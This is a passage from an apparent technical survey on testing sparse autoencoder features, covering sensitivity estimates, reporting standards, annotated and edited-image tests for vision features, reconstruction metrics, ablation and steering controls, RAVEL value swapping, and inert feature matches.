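A word's first letter is easy to check, but most concepts have no ground-truth labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore tested features without labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages on which a feature fires, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages made the feature fire.

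In an SAE with about a million features on Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the examined features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Each feature's firing rate is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten passages. Five firings out of ten are compatible with a true sensitivity from about 19% to 81%. The low firing rates don't seem to come from bad passages. In a blinded comparison, human annotators rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

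Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Among smaller SAEs, sensitivity fell with size in all seven designs, including Matryoshka. Tian and colleagues calculated these averages after excluding features that fired too rarely or that stopped firing when the passage was shortened, which removed 51% of features at the 65,000 size and 79% at the million size. The measure can also overstate sensitivity to a concept. If a feature for female names never fires on "Lily", its examples won't contain "Lily", so the language model may not write a passage with that name.

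*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses paraphrases to measure sensitivity, defined as the probability that a feature that fires on a text still fires when the text is reworded. The paper studies TopK SAEs, which have a fixed budget of k firing features per activation. A feature can therefore stop firing because other features now score higher, even if its own score has barely changed.

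To separate the effects of the budget k and dictionary size, they trained SAEs on GPT-2 with three dictionary sizes and three values of k. The table shows results for rare features, defined as those that fire on 0.5% to 5% of activations. A cutoff is crowded when the scores of the last feature selected and the first one excluded differ by less than 0.01.

| Budget k | Sensitivity of rare features | Inputs with a crowded cutoff |
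|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.645 | 10% |
| 64 | 0.591 | 27% |
| 128 | 0.497 | 54% |

Dictionary size made little difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589. As k rose, reconstruction, the usual measure of quality, improved while sensitivity fell. Of the firings closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared after rewording, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it.

This seems to contradict the other studies. At a higher L0, Chanin and colleagues found fewer misses, and Tian and colleagues found higher average sensitivity. The results may differ because the studies count different firings. Tian and colleagues built their passages mainly from a feature's strongest firings, while a larger k adds many weak ones, which are the easiest to lose. Huang and colleagues also averaged each text's activations into a single vector, so their figures can't be read directly as error rates per token. A feature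 that tracks wording should also stop firing when the wording changes.

They also tried to fix the problem by adding a training term that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors in the paraphrase. On GPT-2, this raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to design it. It helped slightly on Qwen2.5-1.5B and not at all on Gemma 2 9B.

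### What to report

Studies of medical tests have had to settle what an error rate must come with, and STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for diagnostic AI. For a labelled feature, the four counts are the minimum, because readers can compute every rate from them. They mean little, however, without the firing threshold. Researchers often count any value above zero as a firing, which includes many weak ones. Suppose feature A's 650 firings divide as follows:

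| Strength of firing | Firings | Stripes present | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Medium | 150 | 50 | 33% |
| Weak | 400 | 20 | 5% |

Someone who looks only at the strongest examples will think the label is excellent. Raising the threshold to keep only those firings would make that true, but would reduce sensitivity from 80% to 45%. An evaluation published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in August 2024 included an average weighted by firing strength. This weighting is reasonable if only strong firings matter in use. Otherwise, results for each band of strength are more informative than a single average.

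Calculating PPV also requires the natural prevalence, estimated from a random sample of the inputs on which people will use the feature. Sampling by concept gives an efficient estimate of sensitivity but can't be used to estimate prevalence, so a study needs both samples. If only 0.2% of photographs showed striped bellies, feature A's PPV would fall from 25% to 3% with no change in its sensitivity or specificity.

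Every rate should have a confidence interval. A feature with no errors in 50 firings could still have a true error rate of about 6%, since a feature with that rate would show no errors in about one in 20 samples of 50 firings. Feature B's sensitivity, 80 out of 200, has a 95% interval of about 33% to 47%. These calculations assume independent examples. Fifty tokens from three documents contain much less information than fifty tokens from fifty documents, so their interval should be wider.

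Checking subgroups matters because misses are rarely spread evenly. Feature B might fire on 70 of 100 striped bellies on adult birds but only 10 of 100 on young ones, an average of 40%. Absorption makes such gaps likely, because a general feature doesn't fire on inputs covered by a more specific one. Subgroups that might have their own feature, such as a single species or a common word, are worth checking.

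Finally, a report should explain how the researchers chose the feature and the test inputs. If they searched thousands of features for the best match to "striped belly", some of the match will be luck, and only fresh examples give a fair error rate. Huang and colleagues' repair raised sensitivity by 12.3 percentage points on the texts used to select its settings and by 8.8 on new ones. The unrepaired SAEs also had a lower sensitivity on the new texts, 0.467 compared with 0.585. A study that averages over many features should also report how many it excluded beforehand and why, since the features that fire too rarely to test may be the ones that miss most often.

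## Testing vision features with annotated concepts and edited images

A researcher can test whether a text feature responds to "stop" or only to "don't stop" by writing both phrases and comparing the feature's activations. Photographs are harder to vary. A bird's belly, wings and beak depend mostly on its species, so a feature that fires on striped bellies may be responding to the stripes, to the species or to the marsh where the species lives. Ordinary photographs rarely separate these possibilities because they don't show the same bird with a plain belly.

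In *SUB*, Bader, Girrbach and colleagues (2025) tested concept bottleneck models, which predict a list of concepts from an image and use them to name the class. They generated 38,400 images of 33 bird species, replacing one attribute in each image, and found that the models could not reliably detect the new attributes. Given a blue jay with a yellow crown, one model still predicted a blue crown, along with all the other attributes of an ordinary blue jay. Image generators have a similar problem. When prompted for a blue jay with a yellow crown, a standard generator produced an ordinary blue jay, so Bader and colleagues had to link the jay's generation to that of a second bird with a yellow crown.

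### Matching features to annotations

The Caltech-UCSD Birds collection (CUB) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with a yes or no for each of 312 attributes. COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, has labels for 80 kinds of object. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues use these annotations to find the features that match a concept. They trained SAEs on two vision models: CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Each image supplies one activation, and a feature counts as firing if its value is above zero. In terms of true positives, false positives and false negatives, the match between a feature and a concept is

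F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The simplest method picks the feature with the highest F1. Because of feature splitting, though, several features may share a concept. Klotz and colleagues therefore introduce Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit (FBMP), which builds a small group of features that cover different examples of the concept. It chooses them with a variant of F1:

F_β = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP]

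At the recommended setting of β = 0.5, a missed image counts a quarter as much as a false firing, because another member of the group can still cover that image.

Suppose that images 1 to 5 out of ten show a striped belly, and that the dictionary has four features.

| Feature | Fires on images | F1 | F0.5, round one | F0.5, round two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Q | 1 to 8 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
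| R | 4, 5, 9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| S | 1, 2 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0 |

FBMP works as follows:

1. Compare every feature with the five striped images. P has the highest F0.5 and joins the group.
2. Remove the images that P covers from the target, which leaves images 4 and 5.
3. Compare every feature with this smaller target. Firing on images 1 to 3 now counts as a mistake, so S, which only repeats P, scores 0. R scores highest.
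4. Let the group fire whenever P or R fires, which means on images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Its F1 is 0.91, up from 0.75 for P alone, so R stays.
5. Stop, because the group already covers every striped image and a third feature could only leave F1 unchanged or lower it.

The best single feature, Q, reaches only 0.77. Taking the top two features from round one would give P and S, which together score no better than P. With β = 1, the search would start with Q and stop at 0.77 because nothing would be left to cover.

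The MATCHScore is the average F1 of these groups over all concepts. (The paper's formula uses the symbol for "and", but its algorithm combines features with "or".) Larger dictionaries are more likely to match a concept by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE, one of several possible controls, and call the result ΔMATCHScore.

Groups of up to three features matched the annotations better than single features in all four SAE designs tested. When groups could include up to 20 features, half of the CUB attributes needed five or fewer. Every SAE still scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the activations contain information about these attributes that small groups of features don't recover.

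### Editing one attribute at a time

A matched feature may still have the wrong name, like the chest-drain feature labelled "effusion". In one SAE, the feature that best matched "sports ball" fired most strongly on four tennis images, one of which showed no ball. A tennis feature would fit the annotations fairly well, but it would keep firing if someone removed the ball from the picture.

The edited-image test uses pairs of images that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a solid and then a striped belly. Let g be 1 if any feature in a matched group fires and 0 if none does. The test compares g before and after the edit, for the group matched to the added attribute and the group matched to the removed one:

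δ_add = g_add(edited) − g_add(original)

δ_rem = g_rem(edited) − g_rem(original)

TAPAScore = average of δ_add − average of δ_rem

TAPAScore stands for Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score. Suppose the edits in ten image pairs change a solid belly to a striped one. The "striped" group switches on in six pairs and never switches off, for an average of 0.6. The "solid" group switches off in five and on in one, for an average of −0.4. The TAPAScore is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, out of a possible 2. If a dataset's edits only remove things, the first term is set to zero and the maximum is 1, so scores from the two kinds of dataset are not directly comparable.

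Klotz and colleagues describe a high score as causal alignment. Here the image is the cause and the feature's firing is the effect, so the score doesn't show whether the feature affects the model's output. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) test this by changing the feature inside the model and comparing the outputs.

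### Making and checking the pairs

No suitable pairs of realistic images existed, so Klotz and colleagues made two sets, synCUB and synCOCO.

| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | swap one attribute of a bird | remove one kind of object |
| Candidate pairs | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Concepts edited | 43 attributes | 79 kinds of object |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Human review | flagged pairs only | every pair kept |

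synCUB uses the 33 species and 45 attributes from Bader and colleagues, whose images do not show the same bird before and after a change. Flux2, an image-editing model, received a photograph, a second photograph showing the desired attribute, and an instruction to change only that attribute. The edits in synCOCO only remove objects, because adding them often makes a scene implausible.

A classifier trained on the original photographs then checked each pair. If it misclassified the edited attribute in either image, it flagged the pair for review by four of the paper's authors. The automatic check alone is unreliable. On synCOCO, the reviewers also looked at the 2,504 pairs that the classifier had passed and rejected 903 of them, mostly because part of the object was still there.

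Nobody systematically reviewed the synCUB pairs that the classifier did not flag. In a later blind check of 150 flagged and 150 unflagged pairs, reviewers rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs and 10.7% of the unflagged ones, which suggests that about a tenth of the unflagged pairs are faulty. Some of the flagged pairs that were kept are probably faulty too, since the original review removed only 130 of roughly 1,650, or 8%. Faulty pairs lower the TAPAScore even for good features. For example, if an edit fails to make a belly striped, a feature that detects striped bellies should not activate. Because every SAE is tested on the same pairs, the faulty ones affect comparisons between SAEs less than they affect absolute scores.

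### Better matches, weaker responses

Klotz and colleagues tested dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's activations for CUB matched the annotations better as the dictionaries grew, up to 2,048 features, but their TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On COCO, all four designs matched the annotations better as the dictionaries grew, then levelled off, while the TAPAScore of three of them declined in the larger dictionaries. The TAPAScore of the fourth, Matryoshka SAEs, improved up to 2,048 features but was lower overall.

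This may be because larger dictionaries contain more features for particular species or scenes, though the study doesn't test this. A few species features could together match "striped belly" well in real photographs but fail to respond when the belly is edited, because the species stays the same. Overfitting may also contribute on CUB, where two designs reconstructed unseen images worse as the dictionary grew. It is a less likely explanation on COCO, where reconstruction kept improving.

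The effect of dictionary size also depends on the vision model. With DINOv2, the declines were mostly milder, and on synCUB the Matryoshka SAEs responded best at the largest sizes. The recommendation of moderate dictionary sizes is therefore based mainly on results from CLIP, and on dictionaries much smaller than those common in language models. The case for running both tests is stronger because their scores do not always agree. Across all the SAEs trained on CLIP, matching scores and TAPAScores rose together on the bird images, but on synCOCO they were nearly uncorrelated for groups of features and negatively correlated for single features.

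Both tests depend on the annotations. For "striped breast", the matched features responded to a bird that clearly had stripes but that the annotators had not marked as striped. For "orange upperparts", three of the four images that activated the features most strongly showed birds that were orange underneath, so the features probably respond to orange plumage in general. Both cases lower F1, although only the second is a fault in the match between feature and concept. A feature can't be tested if its concept is missing from the annotators' list.

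The editing itself can also affect the features. To measure this, Klotz and colleagues counted how often a group changed state when its attribute had not been edited. This happened in 21% of cases on synCUB and 12% on synCOCO, which they consider low. Some of these changes are legitimate because a feature for "yellow" may belong to the groups for both yellow crowns and yellow throats. Random changes in both directions cancel out in the TAPAScore, but an artefact that silenced many features at once would not cancel out on synCOCO, where only removals count. It would make the features look more responsive than they are.

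### Scoring image patches with captions

Annotated collections cover few subjects, so Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted simulation scoring from text to images. Their method has five steps:

1. Train an SAE on the activations of image patches.
2. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have LLaVA 1.5, a model that describes images, write a caption for each square.
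3. Take the ten images on which a feature fires most strongly. Show a language model the captions from five of them, with the feature's strength on each square, and have it write a label.
4. Give a language model the label and the captions from the other five images and five random ones, and have it predict the strength on each of the 160 squares.
5. Compute the correlation between predicted and real strengths.

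In one SAE trained on bird photographs, this score averaged 0.35 across features. Shuffling the captions lowered it to −0.01, so the captions carry information about where features fire, though they also lose some. A low score may mean that the feature is hard to interpret, that the caption left out what mattered, or that the language model made a poor prediction. A feature can also score high when its label is incomplete. One feature labeled "green vegetation" scored 0.76, although the label writer's examples included a patch of sky where the feature fired as strongly as on a leaf.

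Chiaburu and colleagues compared the method with human judgment in a study with 21 participants and two features, one for branches and one for water. Participants saw the images themselves, described what each feature responded to, and then predicted its strength on new images as low, medium or high. The researchers excluded five people whose descriptions were missing or too vague. The remaining 16 averaged 0.51 on branches and 0.63 on water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88.

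Images that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the model, with a correlation of 0.62 over 14 images. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. The study also covered only two features, both easy to name, so it can't show whether the score ranks features as people would. Researchers need to know this when they compare thousands of features.

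### The Monosemanticity Score and other metrics

The Monosemanticity Score needs neither labels nor annotations. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, designed it to measure how much the images on which a feature fires resemble each other. A separate vision model turns each image into a vector, and sₙₘ is the cosine similarity between the vectors for images n and m. With aₙ as the feature's strength on image n, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the printed formula for N images is

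MS = Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / [N(N − 1)], summed over all n ≠ m

To test the score, they showed 71 people pairs of image sets, each containing the 16 images that most strongly activated one feature, and asked which set looked more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 questions, the majority answer agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the two sets' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 94% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score therefore reflects how much the images look alike, but not whether a label fits them. For example, four tennis scenes look alike whether or not they contain a ball, so a high score would not show that the label "ball" is correct.

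Chiaburu and colleagues computed the Monosemanticity Score, their own patch score and five other metrics for 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and dataset. The other five were reconstruction fidelity, the share of features that fire, how similar the two closest feature directions are, how far the directions lie from real activations, and how many pairs of features ever fire together. Only three of the 21 pairs of metrics had a correlation above 0.6 or below -0.6, and only one of those three had the expected sign. Neither the patch score nor the Monosemanticity Score correlated strongly with any of the other six metrics. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single metric of this kind is enough to verify that features are interpretable.

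Some of the disagreement may come from how they computed the Monosemanticity Score. Suppose a feature fires at full strength on two of ten images and not at all on the other eight, and the two images have a similarity of 0.9. The sum counts the pair in both orders and comes to 1.8. Dividing by 10 × 9 = 90, as in the printed formula, gives 0.02. Dividing by the sum of the weights aₙaₘ, which is 2, gives 0.9. Pach and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average and report values up to 1.00, which fits the second calculation and is practically impossible with the first.

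Chiaburu and colleagues used the printed formula, under which a feature can score low just because it fires rarely. Their average scores ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106. For every vision model and dataset, the SAE design with the most active features scored highest and the sparsest design scored lowest. Individual neurons also scored higher than SAE features at all four layers they examined, the reverse of what Pach and colleagues had found.

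The SAEs also fired an unusually large number of features. The ReLU versions fired about half of their 12,288 features on each patch and the TopK versions a fifth, whereas most of the SAEs in the study by Klotz and colleagues fired 32 features per image. The measure of features firing together was at its maximum in 23 of the 27 combinations, which left little variation to correlate with other measures.

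## Testing reconstruction and causal use

Tests of causal use change a feature inside the model instead of editing the input. These tests cover only what the dictionary has captured, so it makes sense to test the whole reconstruction first.

### How much the reconstruction keeps

Explained variance compares the SAE's squared error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

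The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than the average activation. It gives every direction in activation space the same weight, although later layers may depend on a small component and make no use of a large one.

Loss recovered measures the damage to the model's predictions instead. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the model finish its computation, and records the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen and colleagues define the score as

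loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Here H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H* is the loss with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the loss after zero ablation, which replaces the whole activation with zeros. Suppose the ordinary loss is 3.0, zero ablation raises it to 12.0, and the reconstruction raises it to 3.3. Then

(3.3 − 12.0) / (3.0 − 12.0) = 8.7 / 9.0 = 0.97

An increase of 0.3 in loss may mean the model is much less capable, even with a score of 97%. It lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from 5.0% to 3.7%. The score is high partly because replacing the activation with zeros disrupts the model so badly. If the researcher used the average activation as the baseline instead, and that raised the loss only to 6.0, the same reconstruction would score 90%. The average loss also doesn't show whether the loss rose by 0.3 on every token, or by 3.0 on one token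 in ten and not at all on the rest.

The part that the dictionary leaves out, x − x̂, has no features and therefore no labels. A concept that is rare, or that accounts for little of the variance, could lie entirely in this remainder and barely affect either score. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) trained an SAE on PolarBERT, a model that estimates a neutrino's direction from light recorded by sensors in the Antarctic ice. The SAE's explained variance was 0.994. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction changed the predicted direction by only 0.65° on average, compared with 56° for replacing them with the average activation.

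Even so, the SAE's features lacked some information. A linear probe predicted how concentrated an event's light was with an R² of 0.60 (1 is perfect) from the original activations, but only 0.51 from all the features together. Since the reconstruction is a linear function of the feature values, some of this information is probably in the part of the activations that the SAE does not reconstruct, so searching the features would not find it.

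### Removing, adding and swapping

The remainder also matters when researchers test a single feature. Call it e, so that the original activation is x = D f + c + e. Ablating feature i sets its value fᵢ to zero. If the researcher keeps e, the model receives

x′ = (D f − fᵢdᵢ) + c + e = x − fᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Ablation with the remainder kept is therefore the same as subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation.

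In the earlier toy dictionary, the activation (3, 0.5) made feature 1 fire at 3 and left a remainder of (0, 0.5). Ablating feature 1 gives (0, 0.5) if the remainder is kept and (0, 0) if it is dropped. If it is dropped, a change in the output could come from losing the remainder rather than the feature. Comparing x̂ with x̂ − fᵢdᵢ is also fair, because both leave out the remainder. This isolates the feature equally well, but it tests a model that the reconstruction has already altered.

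Steering adds a chosen amount α of the feature's direction:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

Value swapping replaces the feature's value with gᵢ, the value it takes on a different input:

x′ = x + (gᵢ − fᵢ)dᵢ

*RAVEL* (2024), which introduced a test of how well interpretability methods separate facts, explains why values are swapped. Most possible interventions set a model's internal values to ones that no input would produce. A swapped value occurs naturally, although it may never occur with the rest of the activation.

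Ablation tests whether a feature is necessary for an output, while steering and swapping test whether changing the feature is sufficient to produce that output. Suppose the X-ray model writes "effusion" whenever features 2117 and 880 contribute at least 1 unit in total, and that each contributes 2 units on a typical effusion. Ablating either feature alone leaves 2 units, so the model still writes the word and neither feature is necessary. Adding 2 units of either feature while the model processes a normal X-ray makes it write the word, so each is sufficient.

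If the model instead needed 3 units, ablating either feature would delete the word, but adding only one of them to a normal X-ray would not produce it. Researchers therefore can't infer the result of one kind of test from the other.

### Missed effects and false ones

The two X-ray features with a threshold of 1 illustrate the most common false negative. The model uses both, but because they are redundant, ablating either one alone suggests that it uses neither. Ablating likely substitutes together fixes this.

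Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated SAE features in Gemma 2 2B on tasks that require the model to use information from the prompt, such as copying an earlier word. In one task, the prompt links pairs of trigger words to labels, and the model must find the triggers among other words and give the right label. Ablating nine features of a TopK SAE together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on prompts the model had previously answered correctly. Ablating nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The result shows that the nine features matter as a group, but not that each one matters individually.

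Ablation can also miss an effect because it removes too little. In the toy dictionary, an activation containing 3 units of d₁ and 1 unit of d₂ made feature 1 fire at only 2.4. Ablating the feature leaves 0.6 units of d₁ behind, which may be enough to preserve the model's behavior. In later layers, ablating at the word itself stops having an effect because the model has already moved the relevant information to the last token of the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues left ablation out of their absorption measure for this reason.

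False positives arise most easily from steering. If a feature normally fires between 0 and 5 and a researcher sets it to 50, later layers receive activations unlike any in training, and the output may change for reasons unrelated to the label. Even moderate steering is limited evidence that the feature captures its concept because, as Karvonen and colleagues note, steering a few important features can change the model's behaviour even when the concept is spread across many. Zero ablation is a stricter test because it removes the concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found all of its features.

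But zero can also be an unnatural value. One feature in the neutrino study fired on about 41% of events, and its average strength rose with brightness. Ablating it increased the error in the predicted direction by 15.0° on bright events and 10.9° on dim ones. When Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues varied the feature's strength, the error was lowest at the natural value and rose on both sides. They concluded that the feature had to be near its usual value for the activation as a whole to work properly, and that the model did not use higher values as a sign of greater brightness. The ablation result alone would have looked like strong evidence that the model uses brightness.

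Four controls help separate a specific effect from general damage:

- **A random direction of equal size.** Subtract a random vector as long as fᵢdᵢ. If the output changes just as much, the size of the intervention explains the effect.
- **Features with similar firing rates.** Ablate other features that fire about as often, and preferably about as strongly. Twenty such comparisons, the number used in both the neutrino study and the prompt experiments, give a rough range for the effect of an arbitrary feature.
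- **Unrelated outputs.** Ablating an effusion feature should change mentions of effusions but not of fractures.
- **A dose-response curve.** Change the feature in small steps within its natural range. The output should move steadily in the expected direction. A change that appears only far outside that range, or a V-shaped curve like that of the neutrino feature, suggests damage.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such controls in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*. They had five language models answer questions both directly and after writing out their reasoning, then identified the features that were active at the answer in both cases. Ablating these shared features lowered the probability of the direct answer considerably. Ablating the same number of random features active only for the direct answer had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the total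 change. Ablating the same number of the strongest features had only slightly more effect than ablating the shared ones.

The similarity between the two sets of features was a poor guide to the causal effects measured by ablation. Cases with above-median similarity had an above-median causal effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL combines value swapping with a check on unrelated outputs. Its name stands for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, and it tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. Karvonen and colleagues apply it to SAEs as follows:

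1. Give the model prompts about Paris and Tokyo, and encode the activation at the last token of each name with the SAE.
2. Train a mask that decides, for each feature, whether Paris keeps its own value or takes Tokyo's. Half of the 7,000 training examples reward changing the chosen fact, and half reward preserving other facts.
3. Decode the mixed feature values and insert the result into the model in place of the activation for Paris.
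4. Ask which country Paris is in. The cause score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the new answer, Japan.
5. Ask which language people speak in Paris. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which the model still gives the old answer, French.
6. Average the two scores.

The evaluation uses 3,000 other examples, covering cities and Nobel laureates. If the country changes in 80% of the swaps (the cause score) and the language stays the same in 60% (the isolation score), the overall score is ½(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.70. Two useless methods would score about 0.5. Swapping nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Swapping everything gives scores of about 1 and 0, because it would turn Paris into Tokyo and change the language to Japanese along with the country.

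Results from Gemma 2 2B are consistent with this reasoning. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, swapping the whole activation isolated a city's country at most about half the time. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn what part of the activation to swap, was highly accurate in the middle layers. Karvonen and colleagues obtained an overall score of 0.87 by combining a version of DAS with a learned mask, and they use this as the practical upper limit for SAEs. A perfect score may be impossible, since the model may not fully separate a city's country from its language.

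Karvonen and colleagues leave the remainder out of this test. Adding back the remainder for Paris often lowered the score by about 0.02. They don't explain why, but the remainder may contain information about France that counteracts the swap.

A good RAVEL score also applies to a group of features, which can be very large. Hoang and colleagues' masks for a city's country selected 12,900 features of a ReLU SAE, 2,828 of a TopK SAE and 3,654 of a Matryoshka SAE, each with about 65,000 features. Most of the selected features are inactive for any given city, but the score still can't show that a particular feature labelled "France" controls the answer. Small differences in score between SAEs may be noise, and Hoang and colleagues cite work in which dictionaries with random, untrained parts did about as well at this kind of editing.

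### Three hurdles for a neutrino feature

RAVEL starts from a fact and finds features that control it. In the neutrino study, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues instead began with individual features and required each to pass tests of association, selectivity and causal relevance. They set the passing thresholds in advance and divided a million simulated events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidate features, confirming them and testing their effects.

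To pass the association test, a feature needed an AUC of at least 0.75 for distinguishing events with a concept from events without it. Feature 640 responded to "bright-clean" events, which have a lot of light and few of the signals most prone to noise. Its AUC was 0.91 on fresh events.

The selectivity test accounts for concepts that occur together. Noisy events tend to be dimmer and to differ in other ways, so a feature that appears to detect clean events could be responding to one of those differences. The researchers matched events with and without the concept on the number of signals, the total amount of light, the neutrino's true direction and similar properties, then computed the AUC again. Under the strictest matching, feature 640's AUC dropped to 0.79, but the feature still passed. Most of the SAE's 1,024 features did not correspond to any concept the researchers tested.

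PolarBERT makes the causal test unusually clean. It summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a final component called the direction head computes the direction from those numbers alone, so information can't reach the output by another route. To count as causal, ablating a feature had to meet three conditions:

- It increased the error in the predicted direction by at least 0.05° on events with the concept.
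- This increase was at least two standard deviations above the average for 20 features or sets of features with similar firing rates.
- The difference between its effects on events with and without the concept also exceeded the controls by two standard deviations.

Feature 640 was neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. Ablating it increased the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for the controls, and writing its values from clean events into noisy ones didn't change the prediction.

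Redundancy might have explained this, so the researchers ablated a group of 194 features that all became less active as events became noisier. The direction still barely changed. They repeated the test on three more SAEs and got the same result in two. In the third, the group included a feature that the reconstruction depended on, and ablating the group changed the output by about 10°.

To test whether the dictionary was also wrong for the direction head, they trained some SAEs to preserve only the head's output and others to preserve both the output and the activation. The SAEs trained only on the output had no counterpart to feature 640, while those trained on both had one that did not affect the direction.

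The researchers then trained a second component on the same 256 numbers to predict the size of the error in the direction. Ablating feature 640 multiplied the predicted error plus one degree (added because of the logarithm used) by about 1.36, far more than the controls did. The result held in all four SAEs. Physicists would expect brightness and noise to matter for this task, so Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues treat the result as a positive control, an effect that a working method should detect. This makes the lack of an effect on direction more convincing, because the same ablation did change an output that depended on the feature.

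Causal use is thus a relation between a feature and a particular output. If ablating an effusion feature leaves an X-ray report unchanged, the feature may still affect another output of the same model. The neutrino data were simulated, and few models pass all their information through a single short summary. In a language model, information can take many routes, so a missing effect is harder to interpret.

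### Close matches that never fire

Researchers often skip interventions and claim that an SAE has recovered a feature because one of its directions closely matches the known feature's direction. They measure the match with cosine similarity, usually ignoring the sign. Bal (2026) audited this practice in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a setting where the true features are known.

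The setting is very small and entirely synthetic. A toy network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. Bal trained two TopK SAEs on it, each with 128 dictionary entries. One was good, and the other was deliberately degraded by letting too many entries fire at once. For each of the 22 features, Bal found the entry with the closest direction, gave the network inputs containing only that feature, and ablated the entry.

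In the degraded SAE, ablating 17 of the 22 closest entries (77%) had no effect in this test because they never fired when their feature was present. The same was true of two entries (9%) in the good SAE, although both matched their features almost perfectly.

The 17 cases are the closest matches, and the paper names only one of them, with a cosine of 0.92, as reaching the usual standard for recovery, a cosine of at least 0.90. The abstract nevertheless describes the 77% as a share of features that pass this standard. In a later run with stricter control of the computation, Bal counted only features that reached the standard, and found that 3 of 18 (17%) were inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 (9%) in the good one. These lower figures are a better estimate of how often a recovered feature fails, at least in this toy network.

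A perfect match can fail because of superposition. Elhage and colleagues had seen toy networks store two features as opposite directions, and an SAE may assign one entry to both. Suppose the entry's direction is (1, 0) and the feature's is (−1, 0). Their cosine is −1, a perfect match if the sign is ignored. When the feature is present at size 1, however, the encoder computes

(1, 0) · (−1, 0) = −1

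and ReLU turns this into zero. The entry fires only for the opposite feature. This explained every inert match in the later run.

The same entries still worked for steering. Pushing in the negative direction changed the intended feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. Detection and steering therefore need separate tests, because a monitoring system that relied on one of these entries would never detect the feature, even though an engineer could use the entry to produce it.

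How often this happens in real models is unknown. Bal also tested 83 concepts on an SAE for GPT-2 small, but only seven had a matching entry, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven never fired. One in seven is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. Checking whether a feature fires on examples of its concept takes little compute and can rule out such cases before any ablation.

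### When the effect depends on the prompt

A feature can fire on its concept and affect the output, and still have a different effect in each prompt. Hoang and colleagues measured this by ablating the same feature in up to 64 contexts. For each context i, they recorded the vector Δᵢ of changes in the model's logits, the scores from which it computes the probability of every possible next token. One of their measures of consistency is

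C = average of cos(Δᵢ, Δₖ) over all pairs i ≠ k

C is 1 if every ablation raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, and near 0 if the changes have nothing in common.

They compared the features that RAVEL's masks had selected for the country of a city with features that were active in nearly all prompts of a task such as copying. A single consistent direction was rare in both groups. Among the country features with enough data, the numbers were as follows:

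| SAE | Features analysed | One consistent direction | Some structure across a few directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

The features for copying and similar tasks were even less consistent. Of the 239 selected across the tasks and SAEs, 159 fitted none of the patterns the researchers had defined, and another 74 had effects scattered over many directions. Only three had effects in a single consistent direction. But the 239 include the nine features whose removal reduced accuracy to 18.4%, so their scattered effects don't mean that the model doesn't use them.

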